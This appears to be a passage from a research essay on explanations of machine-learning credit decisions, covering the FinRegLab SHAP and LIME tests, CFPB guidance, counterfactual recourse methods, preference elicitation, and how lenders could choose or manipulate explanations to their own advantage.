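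FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) used credit records from 2009 to 2017 to build four models that predict whether someone will default on a credit card. The models ranged from a traditional logistic regression with more than forty features to a neural network with several hundred. The researchers counted anyone with a predicted risk of default above 10% as refused, and drew a random sample of 3,000 refused applicants. Five companies that sell tools for explaining models' decisions then named four reasons for each refusal. The researchers also used four open-source tools.

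Most of the tools used SHAP or LIME. SHAP estimates a feature's contribution by averaging how much the prediction changes when the feature is left out of different combinations of features. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases similar to a single applicant's, and takes the reasons from the simple model. Some tools then chose the features that most raised the predicted risk, while others chose those with the largest effect in either direction, so they could give something that had counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal.

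Blattner and colleagues had no list of true reasons to check the answers against, so they devised two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four features. If those features explained the refusal, the model should have refused most of the matching applicants too. In the second, they improved the four features and checked whether the model then approved the person. They also ran both tests with four randomly chosen features for comparison.

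| Source of the four reasons | Matching applicants the model approved | Refused applicants approved after the four features improved | Reasons shared by two tools of this type, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by increase in risk | 4% | 13% | 1.8 |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.3 |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | – |

The best tools clearly passed the first test. LIME did only slightly better than picking features at random, and a lender using it to explain a complex model would send out reasons that had little to do with its decisions. The gap was smaller on the logistic regression, which approved 9% of the matching applicants when the SHAP tools chose the features, 18% when LIME did and 27% when they were chosen at random.

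Even two of the better SHAP tools, given the same applicant and the same complex model, shared on average fewer than two of their four reasons. Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, one tool may choose mortgage payments that were 30 days late and another those that were 60 days late, but a letter would probably describe both as late mortgage payments. When the researchers grouped similar features, agreement between these tools rose to 2.25 out of four, so almost half of the list still depended on which tool the lender used.

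In the second test, improving all four features won approval for only 13% of refused applicants, even with the best type of tool. Many of the 3,000 were far from the threshold, and four features out of hundreds cannot change a prediction very much. Blattner and colleagues also point out that features tend to move together, so each one on the list partly stands for a group of related features. A borrower who changes only what her letter mentions may therefore benefit little.

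After finding the features, a lender translates them into "reason codes", the short phrases that borrowers read in their letters. The researchers could not test this step because the company that supplied the data had hidden the names of some features. They report that lenders often use the broad phrases on the official sample form, partly because borrowers understand them more easily, and partly to reduce legal uncertainty and avoid revealing competitively sensitive details.

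### Reasons for refusal and routes to approval

In a second task, Blattner and colleagues asked the companies how each of the 3,000 people could realistically get approved within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. No US law requires such advice, but it is close to the education the senators had in mind.

For the logistic regression, the companies proposed an average of eight changes per person, which would have won approval for 80% of applicants. For one of the complex models, they proposed an average of 62 changes, which would have won approval for 36%. For the other, the neural network with hundreds of features, the figures were 137 changes and 27%. One company found changes that would have won approval for 98% of applicants under the first complex model, but it had to change 235 features for each person. Depending on the model, between a quarter and just under half of the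 proposed changes were also unrealistic, because they were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

The routes shared few features with the reasons. For the complex models, a company's route typically included only one of the four features it had given as reasons for the same refusal. For more than a third of the applicants, the two lists did not overlap. The researchers counted only exact matches, so the true overlap is probably somewhat larger. Still, this is good evidence that a single list of four reasons cannot serve both purposes Congress had in 1976.

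The researchers warn against treating this as a case against complex models, because simple models also fail to capture many of the ways people can improve their finances. In their example, someone advised to pay down her credit cards takes out a personal loan to do it. Her card balances fall but her loan balance rises, so her score may improve much less than the tool predicted. To foresee this, a lender would have to know how one change in a person's finances leads to another, which it cannot learn from credit records alone.

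All these results concern software, and borrowers may do better or worse with a notice than the results suggest. They can ask the lender questions, get advice from a debt counsellor, or spot an error that no tool is designed to detect. But they start with less information than the tools, which had the value of every feature.

### The withdrawn circulars and the rules that remain

In 2022, CFPB Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. A lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defence. The circular added that tools such as SHAP and LIME only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of the approximation. The results above suggest that this warning is well founded. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms. Regulation B already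 forbids lenders to tick the closest reason on the form if it is not the real one.

Knight (2024) argued for a lighter approach. Some new models draw on a vast and changing set of factors, a few of which have no intuitive connection with repaying a loan. Knight warned that lenders may give up these models if they have to comply with the existing rules, and that consumers will gain little in return. The claim about consumers is the stronger one, since a borrower probably learns little from four obscure factors out of several hundred. But compliance does not look impossible, because the better tools in the FinRegLab study could find features closely connected with individual refusals, even in complex models. Knight also considers mainly what borrowers learn, but a duty to state real reasons can deter discrimination even if borrowers can't use those reasons.

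The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), the agency said that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", since it was still reviewing the documents, but said that nobody at the agency should enforce or rely on them in the meantime. Anyone who looks up Circular 2022-03 could easily miss the withdrawal, because in July 2026 the CFPB's own website still displayed the text without marking it as withdrawn.

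Lenders must still give reasons despite the withdrawal of the circulars. The circulars interpreted ECOA, which only Congress can change, and Regulation B, which can change only through a formal rule. An amended version of the official commentary took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB text still contains the remark about four reasons, the "length of residence" example and both methods of comparison. It still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons and to leave out no principal one. It makes no exception for complex models, so the main conclusion of Circular 2022-03 seems to follow from the rules even without the circular.

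Enforcement has changed more than the rules. In the same Federal Register notice, the CFPB announced that it was cutting back its enforcement to what the statutes require, and noted that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers. Borrowers can also sue. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) published advice for consumers' lawyers on continuing to use the withdrawn documents in litigation. But a borrower who wants to sue over a false reason first has to suspect that it is false, and a four-item list that need not even include the words "too short" gives her very little reason to suspect it.

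## Advice on what to change, given by someone who does not know your life

US credit law does not require lenders to advise refused applicants on what to change, but computer scientists have tried to supply that advice. Many of their methods build on a formula from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) for finding the smallest change in a person's features that would alter a decision. The formula uses data about other people to measure the size of a change, and much of the later research tries to replace that measure with one that better reflects the person's own life.

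### Finding the nearest approval

The search starts from the applicant's real features, x, and looks for altered features, x′, that make this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered features and y′ is the output she wants, such as a score of 60. The first term grows as the output gets further from that target. The second term, d, is the distance between x′ and her real situation. λ sets how much weight the first term gets. The program minimises the sum, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. Because the search can get stuck on a mediocre answer, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

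The advice then depends on how the program measures d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread and adding up the results. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. If five past borrowers earn 35, 48, 58, 68 and 90 thousand dollars, the median is 58. The distances from 58 are 23, 10, 0, 10 and 32, and their median is 10. The deviation would still be 10 if the top earner made ten million, so a few extreme cases do not distort it.

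The applicant in the running example can make up her four missing points with $4,000 more income or two more years in her job. If the spreads are $10,000 for income and two years for time in the job, the raise has a distance of 4/10 = 0.4 and the wait has a distance of 2/2 = 1, so the program recommends the raise. Another lender with the same scoring rule but different past borrowers might have spreads of $5,000 and four years. The distances would then be 4/5 = 0.8 for the raise and 2/4 = 0.5 for the wait, and the program would recommend waiting.

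Combining a raise with a longer wait never gives a shorter distance than the better of the two alone. At the first lender, each point she gains through income adds 0.1 to the distance and each point she gains through time adds 0.25, so the program takes all four points from income. It recommends a raise if the spread of incomes, in thousands of dollars, is more than twice the spread of years, and waiting if it is less. Wachter and colleagues want the program to change only a few features because that makes the advice easier to understand. If the program had added up squared differences without scaling them, it would have recommended that she get an $800 raise and stay another 1.6 years.

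Neither calculation includes how hard the change would be for her. The distances would be the same whether she was due a raise in the spring or her employer had frozen pay. Barocas and colleagues therefore call this kind of scaling "somewhat arbitrary" and would prefer a measure of the money, effort or time a change takes, all of which vary from person to person. Wachter and colleagues, however, offered their measure only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for particular people and tasks.

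Their experiment shows how much the scaling matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Without scaling, the search proposed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, because it treated one grade point as no bigger a change than one exam point. With scaling by the median absolute deviation, it did not change the grade average and proposed an exam score of 34.9. That score is possible, but the program had no information about whether this student could nearly double their result.

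### Ruling out impossible changes

A program that searches for changes that would reverse a loan refusal can recommend that the borrower become younger if it may alter any feature. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, were among the first to look for changes that people can make. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, explain that early work typically excluded features such as age and race. The designer draws up one list of changeable features for everybody, so the program doesn't have to ask the applicant anything. But that list will include income even for someone too ill to work longer hours.

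The list also doesn't show how features change together, which caught out the applicant who left her job for a better-paid one. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues addressed this by adding a causal model, a set of equations that describe how some features depend on others. The program changes one feature and uses the equations to work out what happens to the rest.

Suppose each year in the applicant's job brings a $1,000 raise. Her income in thousands of dollars is then a personal base plus her years in the job.

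1. The program works out her base from her present situation. She earns 50 after 3 years, so her base is 47.
2. It sets her years in the job to a new value, *t*.
3. It recalculates her income as 47 + *t* and her score as 47 + *t* + 2*t*, or 47 + 3*t*.

The score reaches 60 when *t* is four and a third, so she needs to wait only 16 months. The simple counterfactual gave a wait of two years because it held her pay constant.

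A causal model accounts only for the links someone has put into it. This one has no equation for changing employers, so it would not show that a new job resets her years to zero. The $1,000 is also a general figure, which may be wrong for her employer. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out partly because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to lay people. They added that counterfactuals can help people spot errors in their data without a causal model. When Budde and colleagues used real loan data, nobody knew the true equations, so they took a diagram of the likely links from earlier work and had a neural network estimate the rest.

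### Asking people what they would rather do

A lender can avoid guessing which changes suit an applicant by listing several routes to approval and letting the applicant choose, though each route listed reveals something about the model. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, object that the list may include nothing that is easy for that applicant, and that people can compare only a few options at a time.

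In an example from De Toni and colleagues, a program recommends that a refused borrower cut monthly spending, but most of that spending goes on treatment for a recent illness. The lender's file would not show this, so the program has to get the information from the borrower. It can then give each feature a personal weight based on how hard it is for that borrower to change. With the first lender's spreads, the raise then has a distance of 0.4 × *w*₁ and the wait has a distance of 1 × *w*₂. The advice switches to waiting once *w*₁ is more than two and a half times *w*₂.

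*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether weighting each change by the researchers' estimate of how hard people find it improves on the plain distance. In a pilot study, 20 crowdworkers each considered 20 imaginary loan refusals and chose between two ways of getting approved, one closer by the plain distance and the other closer by the weighted distance. They chose the weighted option only 36% of the time, so the weights matched their preferences worse than the plain distance did. Preferences also differed between people. One participant, for example, preferred moving from a private to a government employer over asking for a smaller loan, which the researchers had not expected.

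The main study had 41 participants, recruited partly through student mailing lists, who each attended two interviews of about an hour. In the first, they chose one route from each of 25 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to estimate each person's weights. In the second, participants preferred the route that suited their own weights to the route shortest by plain distance 80.2% of the time. Many also had firm limits. One said an income rise of more than 20% would mean changing jobs, and another ruled out any credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments.

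Choudhury and colleagues then combined the limits and weights into a model that predicts which route a person will choose. They report an accuracy of 84.4%, but that is only 27 of 32 predictions, and the choices came from the same study that had suggested the model. The 80.2% figure is much better evidence, because the researchers learned the weights in one session and tested them in another.

*GAM Coach*, an online tool, lets users state their preferences more directly. They rate how hard each feature is to change, from very easy to impossible, and set the range of values they would accept and the number of features a plan may alter. The tool then searches for new plans that fit. Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023) asked 41 crowdworkers to imagine they had been refused a loan and to find a plan they could accept. Of these, 33 chose plans that reflected their stated preferences and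 8 chose from the default plans. The comparison somewhat favours the tailored plans, since participants had just watched a tutorial on setting preferences. Preferences varied widely. For six of the chosen plans, the participant had marked the loan amount as very easy to change, and for nine, the participant had marked it as impossible to change. None of the chosen plans involved more time in a job, so advice to wait would not have matched any participant's choice.

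Participants took nearly nine minutes on average to find an acceptable plan, typically after seeing about 15. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) describes a guided tool meant to be quicker. It proposes one plan at a time and asks the user to rate it and say how achievable each change is. In a pilot study, 12 students playing fictional borrowers tried both this tool and one modelled on GAM Coach. Their ratings of the two did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising with so few people. Several liked the greater freedom of the GAM Coach version, but one said it took too long and confused her.

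De Toni and colleagues reduce the work further by asking up to ten questions, each offering a choice of two to four complete plans. After each answer, their program updates its estimate of the person's weights and picks the most informative next question it can. The final plans required up to about 50% less effort than plans that ignored personal preferences. But the people in this test were simulated, and the researchers had randomly generated how much effort each change would take them. When the simulated users sometimes answered inconsistently and saw only two plans at a time, 40–45% of the avoidable effort remained after ten questions.

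These studies provide good evidence that different people want different advice. They provide much less evidence on whether tailored advice works, because the people in them were either fictional or imagining that they had been refused, and nobody had to carry out a plan. People may also prefer advice that serves them worse, as many did in the experiment with fictional students.

### What the answers reveal and when no route is left

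Questions about the applicant's preferences needn't reveal much about her private life. She can mark longer hours as impossible without saying that she is ill, and the program of De Toni and colleagues would record only that she prefers one plan to another. A lender can therefore give her better advice without searching her social media, so helping her conflicts less with respecting her privacy, at least for her practical constraints.

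Her answers are still information about her. Budde and colleagues assume that people will answer truthfully, because a false answer would only get them worse advice. That is reasonable if the lender uses the answers for nothing else. But an applicant who says she cannot possibly earn more has told the lender something about her ability to repay, and if she expects the lender to keep that answer, she has a reason to lie. GAM Coach runs in the user's web browser, so a similar tool could keep her answers on her own computer, but the lender would then have to let her computer run its model.

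Even truthful answers may leave her with no usable advice. Budde and colleagues simulated borrowers using a model of German credit data with four changeable features: income, savings, and the length and amount of the loan. They randomly made some of these features unchangeable for each person and compared two methods of planning changes. The exact method used the true causal equations and rejected any plan that would give a person a less common combination of features than their current one. The fast method used a neural network and discouraged such plans without ruling them out.

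| Features the person can change | Exact method: plan found that wins approval | Fast method: plan wins approval | Fast method: plan is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

As the constraints tighten, the exact method fails to find a plan for more people. The fast method still gives most of these people a plan, but the plan is often unrealistic. A lender that wanted to appear helpful would presumably prefer the fast method. The applicant may find it more useful to learn that she has no realistic way to get a loan from this lender, since she could then try another lender or stop applying.

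The figures would differ in real life, where constraints are not random. People with little money probably are more likely to have several features they cannot change. Budde and colleagues also report that ignoring personal constraints can hide differences between social groups in how hard or realistic the advice is to follow.

### Whether advice or understanding should come first

Philosophers disagree about whether explanations should mainly offer advice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, who tie autonomy to long-term planning, value recourse as a good in itself. In a passage quoted in *Explanation Hacking*, they describe it as "the power to reverse decisions across a range of counterfactual scenarios". If a kindly manager overturns a loan refusal, the applicant gets her loan but still lacks this power, because the manager may be away next time. The two philosophers also worry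 that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often while having the least time, energy and money to use it.

Vaassen also starts from people's ability to plan but asks for a different kind of information. In his thought experiment, a program called GOV-1 selects candidates for all government jobs. It is more reliable than any alternative, people trust it, and rejected candidates can have someone else review their applications. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who hopes for a government job cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or a place on an international exchange. Vaassen concludes that a system can undermine people's autonomy even if it is accurate, fair and open to challenge, because it hides how they could affect its decisions.

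A counterfactual explanation would reach this student too late, after years of study and a rejection. Students need to know beforehand which factors matter in most circumstances. Vaassen does not think they need every detail, and would leave out a factor that slightly helps a few candidates with unusual backgrounds. He is also wary of letting a program pick one "minimal" change, because what counts as minimal depends on a person's life. He prefers a range of realistic options.

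Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who wrote *Explanation Hacking*, reject the idea that advice should come first. They imagine a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan mainly because of age. Two counterfactuals are true:

- With an age 5 to 10 years lower, the bank would have approved the loan.
- With $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year, the bank would also have approved it.

A program that looks for feasible advice will discard the first and print the second. The borrower learns a possible route to a loan but not the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that such advice shifts responsibility from the bank to the borrower. They compare this to a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke fire safety rules. The landlord tells the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had lined the walls with fountains instead of furniture.

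They would have the bank explain the main factors behind the decision, so that the borrower can work out what would have happened in other circumstances. But they offer no method for finding those factors, and the disagreement between tools in the FinRegLab study suggests that this is difficult.

An explanation of the main reason can also mislead. If the 65-year-old were told only about age, giving up would seem sensible, even though paying off debt and earning more would have worked. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh are right that knowing which routes are closed helps people plan, but so does knowing which are open. The simplest solution is to provide both the main reason and the advice on what to change, and to label each clearly. An earlier paper by Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien proposed treating recourse counterfactuals as recommendations instead of explanations.

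If there is room for either the reason for a decision or advice on what to change, but not both, the explanation should give the reason. Borrowers who know the reason can still ask for advice, but if they receive only advice, they may not realise that there is anything to contest.

### When the same advice hides different reasons

Suppose the applicant's lender also takes 4 points off the score of anyone over 60. A man of 62 earns $54,000 and has 3 years in his job. He would score 60 and get the loan without the deduction, but with it he scores 56. The lender tells him that it would have approved the loan if he had earned $4,000 more, which is what it told the applicant. She had a real shortfall, but he would have got the loan if he had been a few years younger, and nothing in his letter suggests this.

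Barocas and colleagues warn that such advice may lead people to believe that the decision depended on something within their control. The danger grows as the program gets better at avoiding impossible suggestions, because its designer will first exclude traits that nobody can change, such as race.

Limiting advice to what a person can change can conceal a model's use of race. In the law school experiment, Wachter and colleagues let the search change race as well as grades and exam scores. It found that two Black students would have had an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam and been "white". This revealed that the network treated students differently by race. If the researchers had excluded race from the search, the two students would have received advice only about grades or exam scores.

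Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. The same network's counterfactuals for white students never changed their race, even though race affected its predictions.

A lender could run the search twice, once varying every feature and once varying only those the applicant can change. The first search would sometimes show that a trait the applicant cannot change affected the decision, and the applicant could use the second result as advice. This would not reliably detect discrimination, because even an unrestricted search may return a higher income instead of a different race if that is the smaller change. Wachter and colleagues think statistical analysis of many decisions is a better way to find systematic bias, but an individual borrower has no access to the data it requires.

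## When the decision maker gains from the explanation it picks

A program that searches for the smallest change that would get an applicant approved can hide a discriminatory rule without anyone intending it. But a lender may also have a stake in which explanation the applicant gets. If choosing what to tell people is a form of power, as Barocas and colleagues argue, a lender that chooses in its own interest should gain more than one that reveals everything or nothing. Researchers have tested this with formal models and simulations, but hardly ever with real borrowers.

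### A true explanation that costs $900

Suppose the lender in the running example, which scores applicants by adding income in thousands of dollars to twice the years in a job, has two thresholds. A score of 60 earns a loan at 18% interest, and a score of 66 earns one at 9%. The applicant scores 56. The lender tells her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned $4,000 more, but doesn't mention the threshold of 66.

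The statement is true. If she gets the raise, borrows $10,000 for a year and repays it all at the end, she pays $1,800 in interest. With a score of 66 she would have paid $900.

Reaching 66 takes $10,000 more income, five more years in the job or a mix of the two, and for many people that would not be worth $900. But suppose she expects a promotion in the autumn with the full $10,000 raise. If she knew about the lower rate, she could decide whether to wait a few months for it. Since she knows only about the first threshold, she asks for a small raise now and borrows at 18%.

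Barocas and colleagues describe a similar borrower, who wants a loan only if the rate is low. She may not realise that the advice applies to an expensive loan, and may conclude that no better rate exists. They point out that a lender could let her choose a target rate, pick the rate it thinks is right for her, or pick the rate that earns it the most. The last option isn't paternalistic, because the lender isn't trying to benefit her.

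Nobody at the lender has to plan this. A standard search for the smallest change will stop at 60, because 60 is closer to 56 than 66 is. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* warned that there may be several desirable outcomes and that the smallest change is not always the most helpful to know about. A lender could run the standard program, notice that the results suit it and leave the program unchanged.

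Whether the results suit the lender depends on how many borrowers default. If a borrower who defaults repays nothing, and 2% of those with a score of 66 default, the lender gets back an average of $10,682 (98% of $10,900) on each 9% loan. An 18% loan brings in more on average as long as fewer than about 9.5% of borrowers with a score of 60 default. Above that rate, the lender would also prefer her to reach 66, and would have a reason to tell her how.

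### Advice chosen for the lender's benefit

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, worked out what a decision maker would tell people if it wanted only to maximise its own benefit. In their model, each approved person brings the lender

P − γ

where P is the person's chance of repaying and γ is the chance at which the lender breaks even. The lender prepares a limited number of counterfactual explanations and gives one to each refused person, who follows the advice if the loan is worth at least as much to her as the effort. Among the changes she would accept, the lender recommends the one that leaves her most likely to repay.

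A lender like this would tell the applicant how to reach 66, as long as she would still think the loan worth the effort. The lender with two interest rates does the opposite, although it is equally selfish. The formula for the first lender has no interest rate, so a safer borrower is always a better customer. When the interest rate falls with the risk, the lender may prefer her to stay riskier and pay more.

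Even without interest rates, the lender's choice means extra effort for people. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez give an example from real credit card data, a student under 25 whose latest monthly bill was $2,145. The student could have kept the card by following either of two pieces of advice. The easier one was to cut the bill by about $150 and have no more than two months of high spending in six, which would have lowered the predicted risk of default from 16% to 13%. The one best for the bank was to cut the bill by about $400 and have only one such month, which would have lowered the risk to 11%.

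Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez anticipate the objection that the bank is being selfish. They reply that the more demanding advice brings greater self-improvement and probably greater long-term well-being. That may be true of a young person with card debt, but it is a paternalistic argument from the side that profits. The student might have had a good use for the other $250 a month. The bank could have offered both plans, stated the risk each would lead to, and let the student decide.

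The lender can gain still more if it adjusts its approvals to fit its explanations. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the most profitable policy may refuse people whom the lender could have approved at a profit, because a refusal gives them a reason to improve. They illustrate this with a small numerical example (γ = 0.1) that measures effort as a fraction of what the loan is worth to the borrower.

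| Group | Share of applicants | Chance of repaying | Effort needed to join group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100% | – |
| B | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| C | 10% | 40% | 0.4 |

Every group is above the break-even point. If the lender approves everybody, it earns 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.44 per applicant. If it refuses groups B and C and tells them how to join group A, they all do so, since the loan is worth more than the effort, and the lender earns 0.9, about double. Nine applicants in ten have then given up 30% or 40% of the value of a loan that a simpler lender would have granted at once. The explanations they received were true, but the lender refused them in order to give that advice.

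In the experiment with card data, few people improved their chance of repaying when the lender could choose only the explanations. A large share improved when it could also change whom it approved. Because the number of explanations was limited, the most profitable set concentrated on the age groups with the most customers and contained nothing for people over 60. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez corrected this by reserving some explanations for each age group.

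Several assumptions in these results favour the lender. It knows how much effort each change takes, while people know neither its policy nor what it has told others. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez relaxed the last assumption by letting some people see a second explanation, and the lender kept a significant advantage. The results also assume, to everyone's benefit, that following the advice actually makes a person more likely to repay, so no one wastes effort on changes that only make them look creditworthy.

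### Persuading people who do not know the rule

A lender can also profit by giving vague advice to people who are unsure of its rule. Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021) analysed this in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, using a standard model from economics. In Bayesian persuasion, one side knows something the other does not, and announces in advance how it will turn that knowledge into recommendations. The other side understands this policy, works out what each recommendation implies and follows it only if doing so is worthwhile on average.

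In their example, a lender wants an applicant to pay off some debt before it decides on her loan. Only the lender knows whether paying would turn a refusal into an approval, or whether she would be refused or approved either way.

Suppose that approval is worth $2,000 to an applicant and that paying off the debt costs her $500 in inconvenience. Suppose also that there are 100 such applicants, each dealing with a separately trained model, and that paying changes the lender's decision for 20 of them. If the lender says nothing, each applicant estimates that paying has a one in five chance of gaining her $2,000. That chance is worth $400, which is less than the $500 cost, so she does not pay.

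If the lender reveals its rule, the 20 applicants for whom paying matters will pay, and the other 80 will not. But the lender can do better by advising both those 20 and a random 60 of the others to pay. An applicant who gets this advice knows that it is useful to only 20 of the 80 people who receive it. A one in four chance of $2,000 is worth $500, which is what paying costs her, so on average she loses nothing by following the advice.

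| What the lender does | Applicants who pay off debt | Average gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | $0 |
| Reveals the rule | 20 | $300 |
| Gives useful and useless advice in the best mixture for itself | 80 | $0 |
| Advises everyone to pay, and everyone trusts it | 100 | −$100 |

With the mixed advice, 80 people spend $500 each and 20 of them gain $2,000 each, so the total spent and the total gained are both $40,000. The lender gets four times as many people to pay as it would by revealing the rule, and the applicants as a group are no better off than if it had said nothing.

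Harris and colleagues conclude that the lender's best policy never leaves either side worse off in expectation, and that it can leave the lender much better off. For applicants, this is true compared with no disclosure. Compared with full disclosure, applicants in this example lose an average of $300 each. In other cases partial disclosure can leave both sides better off, but the model does not require the lender to share the gain.

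Harris and colleagues also ran simulations based on 9,282 people with home equity credit. The lender always did at least as well with its chosen recommendations as with full disclosure or silence, and on average it did significantly better. Its advantage grew as people became less certain about the rule. These results support fairly directly the claim that withholding information gives the explainer power, although the researchers calculated the borrowers' responses rather than observing them.

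Applicants are protected in this model because it assumes that the lender announces its policy and keeps to it. Real lenders do not announce how often their advice is useless. Without such a commitment, applicants may assume that every recommendation is useful and follow it even when it costs them more than it is worth on average, as the last row of the table shows. The model also assumes that the lender knows each person's costs and that applicants do not share their recommendations with each other. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that applicants who did share them might be able to reconstruct the rule.

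They think this kind of persuasion is usually good for society, since paying off debt is sensible, but recognise that others could use it to encourage harmful behaviour. The applicant who paid off a debt for no reason may benefit somewhat, but she may also have emptied her savings the month before she needed them.

### What counts as harmless advice

A more modest aim is to ensure that acting on an explanation never leaves people worse off than doing nothing. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) calls a response non-harmful if the person's benefit after the change, minus the cost of making it, is at least as great as their benefit before.

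Some popular explanations fail this test because they exaggerate what a change will achieve. In an example from the paper, an insurer calculates a customer's risk as the square of a feature, x². The customer has x = 5, so the risk is 25. The insurer explains its model with the straight line that best matches the curve at that point, 10x − 25. According to the line, cutting x to 2 would lower the risk by 30. The change costs the customer 27, so it looks worthwhile. But the curve flattens out as x falls, and the true risk drops by only 21, from 25 to 4, which leaves the customer 6 worse off.

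Vo and colleagues prove that a simplified model can be safe for everyone only if it never overstates the gain from a change that lowers the risk. They also simulated 100 people responding to three kinds of explanation. LIME, which also did badly in the FinRegLab tests, led 95% of them to make themselves worse off. A curve fitted around each person's current position led 49% to do so. Recommending a specific change and stating its true result harmed nobody, even though the researchers generated the recommendations at random.

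The last result follows from the set-up. The simulated people knew exactly what they would get and what the change would take, and they either followed the recommendation or stayed as they were, so they could turn down bad advice. The applicant who read that she needed $4,000 more moved to a better-paid job, a change the lender had not described, and her score fell. The simulation did not include changes like hers.

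The test also sets a low bar, because Vo and colleagues measure harm against doing nothing. Suppose the applicant thinks a loan at 18% is well worth the effort of getting a $4,000 raise. Advice that tells her only how to get that loan is then non-harmful, because she is better off than if she had done nothing. But she pays $900 more than she would have for the loan she never heard about, and the test does not count her complaint that the advice left it out.

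One of their assumptions would help her, though, which is that the decision maker must state the true outcome of following the advice. For a loan, that outcome includes the interest rate. "Earn $4,000 more and we will lend to you at 18%" is only a few words longer than the original letter and reveals very little about the model, but it would prompt a careful borrower to ask what a better rate requires.

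Vo and colleagues also let a simulated lender choose its advice and its model together to predict repayment as accurately as possible. On German credit data, it scored 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 when it used ordinary counterfactual explanations. All of the simulated borrowers followed the ordinary explanations, but only 84% found the advice chosen for accuracy worth following.

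### Models that look fair when someone checks

Regulators and auditors sometimes use counterfactual explanations to check whether a model treats groups equally. If women need much larger changes than men to get a loan, the model may be treating them unfairly. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a dishonest owner could defeat this check. They trained models whose ordinary explanations listed similar changes for both groups in most tests, while the owner could still produce explanations with much smaller changes for members of a favoured group.

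They tested four ways of generating explanations on two data sets. For German credit applicants, where the favoured group was men, the hidden advice required changes 1.8 to 2.2 times smaller than those in the advice an auditor would see. For data on violent crime in American communities, where the favoured group was communities without a Black majority, the changes were 2.3 to 20.1 times smaller. The manipulation had little effect on accuracy. On the German data, an unmodified model was right 71.1% of the time and the manipulated ones 69.0% to 72.0%. On the crime data, the unmodified model was right 81.2% of the time and the manipulated ones 77.9% to 81.1%.

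These experiments show that an owner could do this, but they aren't evidence that any lender has. The owner also has to know which method the auditor will use. An auditor could keep the method secret, but that would make it harder for honest lenders to know how to comply, and Slack and colleagues think audits may well be public.

They found three partial defences. Starting the search from a randomly altered version of a person's data cut the largest advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times, though that model's accuracy was only 75.3%. A smaller model was also harder to manipulate, but less accurate. The third defence, letting the search change fewer features, prevented the manipulation with almost no loss of accuracy. But leaving race or age out of the search can conceal their effect, so an auditor who restricts the search to prevent one kind of concealment may make another easier.

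### Many true explanations of one decision

A lender can choose among valid explanations to its own advantage without tampering with its model. Infinitely many combinations of a raise and more years in her job would have brought the applicant's score from 56 to exactly 60, and each is a correct explanation. Checking that the lender's explanation is true will not reveal why the lender chose it.

Explanations can also vary widely between programs on real data. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows this for ten counterfactual methods applied to a single applicant from an Australian credit dataset. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), such differences are particularly likely when methods aim for different qualities, such as a small change or a realistic one. These qualities are all reasonable, so a lender could defend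 almost any choice of method.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found the same problem with lists of important features. They applied four explanation methods to one person's result from a 12-feature model that used census data on income. One method gave great weight to the first feature, while another ranked the ninth as the most important.

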